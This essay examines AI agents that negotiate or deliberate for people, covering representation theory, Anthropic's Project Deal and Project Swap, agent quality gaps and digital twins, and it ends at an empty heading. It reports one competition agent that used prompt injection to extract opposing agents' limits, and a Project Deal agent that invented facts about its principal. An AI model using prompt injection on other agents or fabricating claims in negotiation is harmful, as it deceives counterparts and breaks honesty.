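# Whose Values an AI Should Serve When Each Person Has an AI Advocate

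## What it means for an AI to represent someone

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can send messages, make offers, fill in forms and cast votes. People have begun to use such agents to bargain, vote and deliberate for them, a role that until now belonged to lawyers, brokers and members of parliament. The person an agent acts for is its principal. An AI advocate is an agent that acts for one principal in dealings with others. A mediator is an AI that, like an arbitrator, stands between several people and represents none of them in particular.

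*Habermolt* (2026), a paper about a platform where agents deliberate for people, describes an AI representative as a persistent agent that starts from a person's views and takes part when the person cannot. The persistence matters because an advocate keeps making commitments after the person it represents has stopped watching, and other people rely on those commitments. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for advice can read the answer and ignore it.

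### One advocate each, or one AI for everyone

When a decision affects many people, each person can have an AI advocate that deals with the other advocates, or a single AI can consider everyone's claims and make the decision itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between aligning an AI with one principal and aligning it with several (alignment means making AI systems act reliably on human values). A single AI and separate advocates both need an aggregation rule, the method that turns several people's claims into one decision. With separate advocates, the rule is easier to overlook because it is part of the voting procedure or the order in which the agents speak.

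*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared having an AI agent argue for each person, having a single AI decide, and having people speak for themselves. Its 746 American participants helped to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, using all three processes in random order. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. In another, a single model interviewed the participant, added four mock interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget alone. In the last, the participant argued directly with four AI agents. Average satisfaction out of ten was 6.9 with an agent, 6.1 with the single AI, and 7.6 when participants spoke for themselves. Participants rated having an agent and speaking for themselves about equally fair.

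Nobody in the experiment faced another human being, so the scores measure how it feels to have an agent and are weak evidence of how people with real conflicts would fare. Participants also rated how accurately their agent had spoken for them, and those ratings explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between having an agent and taking part directly. A more accurate agent would probably not have closed that gap, because some people wanted to take part themselves.

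The same researchers ran 5,947 discussions in which agents spoke for simulated people. The final budget was closer to a simulated person's own when that person told their agent to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than agents built on any of the four other models, and those built on Mistral Large had less. These differences were smaller when every agent ran on some version of Google's Gemini. An agent quality gap is a difference in results that arises because some people have more capable advocates than others. This problem is specific to arrangements in which each person has their own advocate.

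### What the advocate should aim at

Suppose a tenant tells her agent to get her the lowest rent it can. The agent finds a flat that rents for $1,400 a month on a six-month lease or $1,500 a month on a two-year lease. She hasn't said how long a lease she wants. If she takes the six-month lease, she will regret it, because she will save $600 in rent and then have to spend $2,000 on moving.

According to *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), every designer of an AI advocate must choose between following a user's explicit instructions and following the broader intent behind them. The paper cites, among others, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose longer list of what an AI could follow runs from instructions to moral values.

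An agent that aims to follow her instructions signs the six-month lease. It would also sign for a cheaper flat with no heating, since she did not mention heating. An agent that aims to follow her intentions would reject the unheated flat, because anyone who asks for a low rent still wants a habitable flat. But it cannot use her intentions to decide on the six-month lease, because she had not thought about how long she would stay.

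It could turn to her preferences. Stated preferences are what a person says she wants, as distinct from what is good for her. Shown the two rents side by side, the tenant may well say $1,400. Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from what she does, and the usual way to infer them is a formula that goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give it as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

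Here $P(c)$ is the probability that she makes choice $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of that choice, which measures how good she can expect it to be. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best option. If she is choosing between two flats $a$ and $b$ with known outcomes, the odds that she takes $a$ rather than $b$ are $\exp(\beta(U(a)-U(b)))$.

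If she has moved three times in four years, each time to somewhere cheaper, the formula gives a high utility to low rent and little weight to staying put. But her choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in utility. Reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same, so the record fits equally well a woman who hates cheap flats and consistently chooses them. We reject that reading because of what we already assume about people, not because of the data, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a bias towards simpler models cannot rule it out. She may also have moved because her landlords kept selling, in which case the moves don't show that she cares little about staying put. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that revealed preferences combine a person's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, with no way to tell them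 apart.

Informed preferences are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. This target accounts for the regret, because she would take the two years if she knew the consequences of moving. The drawback is that the agent then acts on a choice she has never made. Idealised values go further. They are the values a person would hold if better informed and given more time to reflect, and some proposals for a single AI that serves everyone use them as the design target. Such a proposal must also specify its extrapolation base, the set of people (or other beings) whose values the AI idealises and combines.

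The tenant's interests are what is good for her, whether or not she asks for it. People's interests usually match their informed preferences. In her case, the two would differ only if she fully understood the cost of moving and still wanted the short lease, perhaps because she likes to feel that she could leave. An agent serving her interests might still sign a two-year lease, on the grounds that a settled home would be good for her.

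Moral values also concern other people. The agent might get the tenant's rent down to $1,350 by inventing an offer from another landlord. This might serve her instructions, her informed preferences and her interests, but the agent would still be lying to her landlord.

An agent negotiating a lease for a tenant should often just ask her what she wants. But the lease has thirty clauses, the landlord may want an answer by noon, and she got an agent so that she wouldn't have to deal with every clause herself. The agent therefore needs some standard for deciding which questions to ask her and how to settle the rest.

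### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long had a similar debate about human representatives. Hanna Pitkin began *The Concept of Representation* (1967) with the word's original meaning, to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the two roles that she and others debated: a delegate, who does what the principal would do, and a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what is best for the principal.

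Edmund Burke made the classic case against representatives acting as delegates in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774. His colleague had told the city that voters' instructions should bind their member of parliament. Burke answered, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He also argued, more practically, that under binding instructions one set of men deliberates and another decides, and those who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

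That second argument fits the tenant's agent rather well. While haggling, the agent may learn something the tenant did not know when she gave her orders, for instance that the landlord means to sell in the spring. But the argument fits less well than it did in 1774, because the agent can now reach her by phone. A case for letting the agent decide therefore has to rest on her limited attention, not on the difficulty of reaching her.

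Burke's idea of a trustee also fits AI advocates poorly, because his trustee served the whole community rather than Bristol alone. Parliament, he said, was not a congress of ambassadors, each maintaining an interest "as an agent and advocate, against other agents and advocates", and a member should refuse to promote a local interest that plainly harmed the rest of the community. Giving each person an advocate comes close to creating the congress he described. Andrew Rehfeld, whose 2009 critique the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, splits the old distinction between trustee and delegate into three: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far sanctions can sway the representative. The tenant's agent can aim at her good alone and rely on its own judgement of that good, which makes it a trustee in how it judges, but she can switch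 it off whenever she likes, which makes it closer to a delegate in its exposure to sanctions.

Fulay and colleagues describe the two roles in machine-learning terms. A delegate is trained by behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to imitate the choices a person has made. A trustee is trained to maximise a learned score meant to capture the person's true welfare. The tenant's delegate would therefore copy her mistakes, while her trustee would act on any mistakes made by whoever estimated her welfare.

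Pitkin declined to pick a side. She held that a representative must act in the principal's interest, but in a way the principal does not object to, and that the principal's wishes must remain "potentially there and potentially relevant". An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* objects that she never adequately explains how to identify anybody's objective interests, and that she falls back on judging representatives by the reasons they give when they disobey. By that standard, an agent that signs the two-year lease owes the tenant an explanation, which she may reject. This is a decent rule for members of parliament, but a weaker check on a language model, which can produce a fluent justification for either lease.

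### Why "perfect tracking" is ambiguous

Fidelity is how closely an advocate's choices match those its principal would make or endorse. Conflicts between people are not the only problem that would remain as models improve, because the choice a person would make can also differ from the one she would endorse. Left to herself, the tenant would have made the six-month choice, but a year later she would endorse the other one, so no advocate could match both.

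Sometimes a person has no preference for an AI advocate to match. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss preferential gaps, pairs of options where a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A gap differs from a tie, which a small improvement to either option would break. Many people choosing between a flat near their mother and a flat near their work would still be undecided if one became ten dollars cheaper, but their agent would have to sign for one of them. A single utility scale can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

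People also change their minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways this happens: people learn, reflect, take up a new way of life, or adapt to what is available to them. Adaptation is worrying for an advocate, because a tenant who has spent ten years in damp flats may ask for very little. Common training methods don't allow for any of these changes, because they fix the record of people's preferences when developers collect the data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says the finished model therefore works towards a static snapshot while the user keeps changing. Even with perfect updating, an advocate would have to choose between what a tenant wants when signing a lease and what the tenant will want later, while living under it.

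A third difficulty is that people form many preferences only when somebody asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour an account in which a person evaluates the options by several standards (cost, comfort, closeness to family), weighs those standards against each other where she can, and only then arrives at a preference. The tenant had not done this weighing until the agent raised the length of the lease, so how the agent raises it will affect the result. "Would you pay $100 a month for security?" and "Would you give up security to save $100 a month?" describe the same two leases, but people are known to answer such questions differently.

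An advocate could also come to shape what its principal wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that methods which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not truly want. An advocate can come to match its principal better because either of them changed, and a test taken afterwards cannot show which one did. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that try to deal with this problem, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

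Some evidence suggests that people's preferences shift in practice. Anthis and colleagues asked participants for their own preferred budget before and after each process. It shifted by 13.9 percentage points on average when an agent spoke for them, and by 15.4 when they took part themselves. Part of this may be noise, since few people would split a budget the same way twice. The 1.5-point difference between the two is the firmer finding. A shift is also not bad in itself, because the point of deliberating is that minds can change, and constructivist political theorists hold that representation always helps to form the interests it is supposed to convey.

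Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They would align an AI with the standards that go with its social role, as we do with people. A good letting agent, for example, mentions the length of the lease before anyone signs, whatever the client turns out to prefer. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require the client to have a settled preference, and it would have protected the tenant. But it raises the question of who sets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think they should be negotiated among everyone with a stake, which includes landlords and the companies that make the agents, since both are affected by how hard tenants' agents bargain. A role's standards can therefore limit as well as protect an advocate's loyalty, meaning its freedom from duties or incentives that pull against its principal.

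### What to ask of any arrangement

Five questions separate one arrangement from another, and the tenant's case already contains them.

- What does the advocate aim at? A product that promises to "act for you" could mean anything from her literal words to her long-term good.
- How does anybody check fidelity? The tenant's answer before the negotiation, her answer after it and her bank balance two years later are different tests, and an agent can pass one and fail another.
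- Who can correct the advocate? The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, contrasts choosing a representative who already shares one's aims with watching and punishing one who may not. Somebody who cannot follow what the agent does has to lean on the choosing.
- How do the claims of different people combine? In a vote the aggregation rule decides. In a bargain much depends on each side's fallback, which is what a party gets if no agreement is reached (bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point). A tenant who can stay where she is will get better terms than one whose lease ends on Friday, even if they use the same agent.
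- Who has no advocate? Every scheme of representation leaves some interests unvoiced. Here it might be the applicant who wrote to the landlord himself, that evening after work, and found that the flat had gone at noon.

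## Anthropic's Project Deal, where some people had weaker agents

The applicant who lost the flat had no agent. People can also lose out because their agent is less capable than the other side's. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a market where it could measure how much they lose. For a week, AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published the following April, reports the results.

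### How the market worked

Claude began by interviewing each volunteer for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, and gave each person a budget of $100. (It paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold.)

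The agents then met in a channel on the company's Slack. Each turn went to an agent chosen at random, which could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language without going back to their principals for approval. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus one, led to a real exchange of goods, and participants did not learn which it was until they had answered a survey about all four. Nobody handed over a real possession on terms that Haiku had negotiated, so the losses described below are simulated.

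In the real run the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

One participant came away with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately Claude had modelled his preferences. Claude had clearly understood his taste, but a second snowboard is worth much less to him than the first, so his taste was a poor guide to what he should buy next. A better model might not have helped, since Opus made this purchase and had only a short interview to go on. Another agent made up facts about its principal's life. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, it said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place.

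### What the stronger model gained

Anthropic compared each person's results in the two mixed runs. Each participant had the same belongings and instructions in both, so a consistent difference between Opus runs and Haiku runs suggests the model caused it. People completed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus, which is a big difference given that the average person completed about 5.4 deals (186 deals among 69 people, with two people in each deal). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand experiments.

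Opus also got better prices. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, and Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average. It offered a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku offered the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

A weaker agent costs its principal money when buying, too. Anthropic fitted a regression to all 782 deals across the four runs. In simplified form it is

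$$\text{price} = \text{item} + \text{run} + 2.68\,S - 2.45\,B + \text{error}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the seller has Opus and 0 if the seller has Haiku, and $B$ works the same way for the buyer. The item term accounts for some goods being worth more than others, and the run term for differences between the four markets. For the same item, a buyer with Haiku pays $2.45 more than a buyer with Opus, which is a lot when the median price is $12. Someone with Haiku who made 5.4 deals at these rates, half of them purchases, would lose about $14 over the week.

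The raw average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression estimate of $2.45, probably because the two averages cover different goods. Even the regression estimate may be too high. It includes only completed deals, and Anthropic points out that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

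*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found a smaller penalty in retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if both sides' agents had been equally capable. In Project Deal the buyer's penalty was about 12% of the average price. Weaker agents may have lost more in Project Deal because a colleague's old bike, unlike goods in a shop, has no list price. At these rates, the tenant with the $1,400 flat would pay between $28 and about $171 extra a month, though her real loss could fall outside that range because neither rate comes from leases.

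The same article describes an agent that failed in a different way, on fidelity. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. The buyer would have been better off with no deal, despite the discount.

### Whether anybody noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants rated their satisfaction with Opus deals 0.217 points higher out of seven, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

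The fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, an agent that overpaid when buying and undercharged when selling would get ratings on both sides of 4 that average out to "fair". Also, a buyer who pays $24 has no reason to call the price unfair just because a better agent would have paid $21.

Participants also ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in each of the four runs. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. A sign test measures how surprising such a split would be if the model made no difference. In that case each of the 28 rankings would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11, in either direction, is

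$$p = 2\sum_{k=17}^{28}\binom{28}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.345$$

Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, so the rankings don't show whether people preferred what Opus got them or were indifferent. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to agree to reach the usual 5% threshold. Even if two thirds of all people would prefer their Opus run, a sample of 28 would reach that threshold only about 38% of the time. The data are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, so it's possible that people can't tell the difference, and also that most prefer their Opus run.

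The rankings may not measure whether participants noticed that a weaker agent had done worse for them. Someone whose Haiku agent paid $3 too much for a book they loved could sensibly prefer that bundle to a cheaper one without the book. On the other hand, the survey showed participants the results of all four runs, while an ordinary customer with one agent would see the price it paid but not the two extra deals a better agent would have made. Anthropic's worry is therefore plausible, but its survey is too small to confirm it.

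The results are also hard to generalise because the participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap belongings with a budget from their employer. They were also colleagues, and one told Claude it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". With a salary or a car at stake, people would have more reason to check what their agent had done, but the other side would also have more reason to exploit a weak one. Both models came from one developer, so the experiment didn't measure the gap between agents from rival companies.

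### How much instructions matter

Project Deal offers little evidence that people with a weaker model can make up for it with better instructions. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who wanted their agent to bargain aggressively. These participants' items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher than other people's on average. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices. They also didn't significantly change the chance of a sale or the prices that buyers paid. In a later book exchange, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the model again made more difference to negotiating outcomes than the instructions did.

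But "no significant effect" means little in a sample this small. Anthropic estimated that aggressive instructions raised the chance of a sale by 5.2 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.43, which implies a plausible range from about −8 to +18 points. Having Opus raised the chance of a sale by an estimated 7 points or so, which narrowly missed significance, so the instructions could have mattered more than the model.

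A much larger experiment suggests that instructions do matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In the final round, every agent negotiated twice with every other agent in each scenario: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those in a preliminary round. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic to the other side's needs) and dominance (being forceful about one's own). A prompt could score high on both.

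Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made but caused more negotiations to collapse.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points from each deal, while a dominant agent closes 70% and earns 60. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 45 points and the dominant one 42. If the principal has a fallback worth 20 points, the warm agent averages 47 and the dominant one 48. An aggressive agent therefore tends to suit someone with good alternatives better than someone without them. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as cautioning that warmth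 may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if the other side treats it coldly.

These results are correlations. The contestants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have been better at writing prompts in general. The agents met only other AI agents and had no history with them, so the results may not carry over to a landlord and tenant who will deal with each other for years.

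The competition also produced tactics that would make no sense against a human. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the model reading it obeys them. It got opposing agents to reveal what they were willing to offer, then held out for at least that much. It ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its counterparts were afterwards. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and employment negotiations instead had a prompt that told it to analyse both sides' priorities and set a walk-away point before it began, and to keep this reasoning hidden. Its counterparts were unusually satisfied.

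So agents can differ in quality because of their instructions as well as their models. Apart from the study's size, the most likely reason Project Deal found no such effect is that participants put little effort into their instructions. They mentioned a style, such as an exasperated cowboy, in a short chat, while the contestants tested and revised their prompts in order to win. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. Gaps in prompting skill should be easier to close than gaps between models, because anyone can copy a good prompt for free. But a published prompt would also help the other side's agent and show attackers what to target.

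### Whether cheap agents level the field

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents could widen the gap between rich and poor in ways that earlier technologies did not. They define agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes caused by unequal access to agents and by differences in the agents' quality and number. One part of their argument is about scale. A person who can pay for a hundred agents is closer to an employer with a workforce than to someone with a better laptop. The other part is about competition. If my landlord gets a better negotiating agent, I may pay more rent, whereas my neighbour's faster laptop doesn't make mine any worse. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their best agents for customers who pay more. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continuing inequality in the most valuable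 uses.

The reply is that most people have never had a negotiator. Rich people and companies hire lawyers and brokers, and a cheap agent would give everyone else something similar. Sharp and colleagues suggest that consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and claim benefits people are entitled to. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could do a lot to reduce it.

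Some evidence suggests that cheap agents would be good enough for this. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on scenarios from an MBA negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had just finished a semester of training. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in bargaining games and found that the people and the models created about the same total value. This is weaker support because the study compared groups of people with groups of models, and a model that trades well with other models may still do badly against a determined human.

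Both arguments can be right, because one compares having a weaker agent with having none, and the other compares it with having a stronger one. The ruby's owner would get $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Haiku leaves her $30 worse off than Opus would, but $35 better off than having no agent if the ruby would otherwise have gone unsold. Project Deal measured only the difference between Haiku and Opus. It had no run in which people haggled for themselves, so it doesn't show whether the people Haiku represented would have done better alone. It also didn't test the worry about scale, because every participant had one agent.

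The levelling argument is strongest where a trade can benefit both sides. A weak agent that finds a buyer for an unwanted bike makes both buyer and seller better off, even if a strong agent would have got a higher price. The argument is much weaker in a contest with one winner. If twelve people apply for the same flat, the applicant with the second-best agent still doesn't get it, and giving everyone a basic agent may mean that the flat goes to whoever bought a better one. Applicants without an agent would then be worse off than before. Sharp and colleagues raise a similar concern that people without agents could lose out if governments start designing public services around agents.

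Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, a proposal to treat access to a good enough agent as something every citizen is owed as a matter of justice. This would set a minimum, and some people could still have more powerful agents or more of them. The proposal would help people who now have nobody to negotiate for them. It would not have removed the gap in Project Deal, where everyone already had a free, working agent and those with Haiku still got worse prices. The minimum might also have to be high, because Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more on their agents and so suffer more when an agent is bad.

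*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* reviews another remedy, in which agents carry credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. This could work fairly well in a market for second-hand goods, because a Haiku buyer who can't deal with an Opus seller can usually find another seller. It would help the tenant less, because she wants a particular flat. If its landlord uses a stronger agent than hers, the rule would prevent a bad deal, but it would also stop her from renting the flat.

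## Anthropic's Project Swap and what an agent learns from a short interview

Project Deal measured prices, but prices can't show whether an agent understood its principal, as the man with two identical snowboards found. In Project Swap, a sequel published on 24 September 2026, Anthropic designed the market to test how well agents represented people. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. Clubic, a French technology site, and *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, both put the number of employees at 201. Each employee chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agent then pitched the book and haggled with other people's agents on a trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

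Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's. This directly checks how well the agent represents the person's preferences, because it doesn't depend on what the agent later got. A book swap suits this purpose well because second-hand paperbacks are worth about the same, so a good result depends mostly on matching the person's taste.

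### What agreement on 61% of pairs means

Ten books make 45 pairs, and for each pair the agent either agrees with its principal about which book is better or does not. The agents agreed with their principals on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45. A random ranking would get 22.5 right on average. Statisticians often express this kind of agreement as a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{45} \approx 0.61 - 0.39 = 0.22$$

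Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, random ones average 0, and exactly reversed ones give −1.

Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation. For any one person, that score is hard to distinguish from luck, because a random ranking gets at least 27 pairs right about 24% of the time. But random rankings would almost never average that high across about 200 people, so the agents as a group clearly did better than chance.

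Agreement on pairs is also an indirect guide to the top of the list, which matters most in a swap. Suppose the agents' mistakes follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which every extra pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. An agent that gets 61% of pairs right would then put its principal's favourite book first about 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a random ranking. The book it ranked first would come a little below fourth, on average, in its principal's own ranking, while a book picked at random would average 5.5.

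### Good trades and the wrong book

Consider an invented reader who tells Claude that she loved a space opera last summer. She doesn't mention that she has had enough of them for now. She and her agent would rank five books like this:

| Book | Her ranking | Her agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Comic novel | 1 | 2 |
| Memoir | 2 | 4 |
| Crime novel | 3 | 3 |
| Space opera | 4 | 1 |
| Naval history | 5 | 5 |

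The agent gets six of the ten pairs right, which is close to the average in Project Swap. She brings in the naval history, and her agent swaps it for the comic novel, then swaps that for the space opera. The agent ranks these three books fifth, second and first, so by its ranking no agent could have traded better. But she ranks them fifth, first and fourth, so a less skilled agent that failed to close the second deal would have left her with her favourite book.

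Anthropic found that the real market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their participants, and that the trading itself went well. Missing information can do damage in another way too, by preventing good trades. People gain from swapping books only because their tastes differ. If Ana has a thriller and would prefer a memoir, and Ben has the memoir and would prefer the thriller, they should swap. But an agent that has learned little about its principal may fall back on what most readers like. If most readers prefer thrillers, Ana's agent will refuse the swap, and both will go home with the wrong book. (The same tendency could matter on a platform like Habermolt, where agents deliberate for people, because it would make the agents' opinions too similar.)

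### Stronger models and ruthless instructions

According to Clubic, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. These more cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. According to both press reports, ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents running on Opus scored about 0.12 higher than those running on Haiku.

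Clubic reports that the score uses the ranking Claude made, not the participant's. If so, the 0.12 difference measures how much better Opus is at getting what the agent predicts its principal wants. With 1 point for a first choice, 0 for a last choice and equal steps between, the reader's agent in the example gets the space opera and scores 1 by its own ranking but 0.25 by hers.

Anthropic may have had a practical reason to use Claude's ranking. Participants ranked only ten books, but 201 people in six offices would have brought in an average of more than thirty books per office.

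The principal would still get some of what a stronger model gains on its own ranking. Under the Mallows model, with agreement on 61% of pairs, moving up one place in the agent's ranking means moving up about 0.3 of a place in the principal's. The 0.12 gain from Opus would then be about 0.04 for the principal, and the 0.02 gain from ruthlessness would be less than 0.01. In a ranking of ten books, 0.04 is about a third of a place. A stronger model might also understand the chat better, but a score that takes Claude's ranking as correct would miss that benefit. The real advantage of Opus could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.12.

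The small effect of telling agents to be ruthless doesn't show that instructions matter little in general. The cooperative agents were also trying to get a good book for their own principals, so the two sets of instructions had much in common. Both were also about how to bargain. An instruction about the reader's tastes, such as "No more space operas," would have helped the invented reader more than either set.

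Principals seem to have lost little when their agents cooperated. An agent's ranking of the books is only an estimate of what its principal wants, so a principal whose agent accepts a lower-ranked book may lose little or nothing. But the other principal's benefit is equally uncertain, because that agent's ranking is also an estimate. The 0.02 figure is useful to someone choosing instructions for their own agent, but setting rules for a whole market would require comparing a market where every agent is ruthless with one where every agent is cooperative.

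### How well a model can imitate one person

Researchers have tried to model individuals using far more information than a five-minute chat provides. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about a real person so that it can predict that person's answers to new questions. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calls their results encouraging, with a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

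Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, meaning how often they give the same answer when asked again. If a twin matches 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the twin's relative accuracy is 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, because a twin can't be expected to predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat, but it also gives the twin credit for lucky guesses. Suppose the participants in Project Swap had ranked their ten books again a week later and agreed with themselves on 80% of pairs. The agents' 61% accuracy would become a relative accuracy of 76%. But guessing alone gets 50% of pairs right, so the agents would have covered 11 of the 30 points between guessing and the participants' own consistency, or 37%.

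*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports a much larger test, with less encouraging results. It covers 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes, such as people's attitudes towards hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was a language model given one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers, and were only modestly more accurate than those of the same model with no personal information.

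A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers ($0.20^2 = 0.04$). People answer inconsistently, which explains part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. Even if people's answers in two rounds had a correlation of only 0.5, a perfect twin could reach about 0.7.

High accuracy and weak correlation can occur together. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and a model that predicts yes for everyone is therefore right 80% of the time. If people give the same answer 90% of the time when asked again, the model's relative accuracy is 89%, higher than the figure for the twins built from two-hour interviews. But it uses no information about any individual, and it is wrong about every person who would say no. A high accuracy score therefore means little until researchers compare it with a generic model's score on the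 same questions.

For some purposes a generic model is good enough. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which presents a dataset of over 2,000 people for building digital twins, tests separately whether twins match the individuals they imitate and whether they reproduce the average effects of experiments. A company choosing between two slogans mainly needs the averages, where individual errors can cancel out. Researchers can also correct an average that is off. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) cites one method, prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of real answers to adjust an estimate based on many simulated ones.

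None of this helps someone who needs an advocate. Ana's agent can't work out whether she likes thrillers from the fact that a model overestimates the public's taste for them by five points. People also most need an advocate to represent them accurately where they differ from everyone else, because a generic agent would already get the rest right.

The 61% in Project Swap may include some of this generic accuracy. If most people would rather read a bestselling novel than a tax manual, an agent can get that pair right without listening to its principal. The twins' 0.20 is a stricter measure of individual understanding because it compares different people's answers to the same question, so knowing which answer is popular doesn't raise it. The agents' 0.22 and the twins' 0.20 therefore measure different things, even though the numbers are close. A simple control would be to have Claude rank the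 ten books without seeing the chat. If it still got 58% of pairs right, the five-minute conversation would have added only three points.

### What to ask, and when

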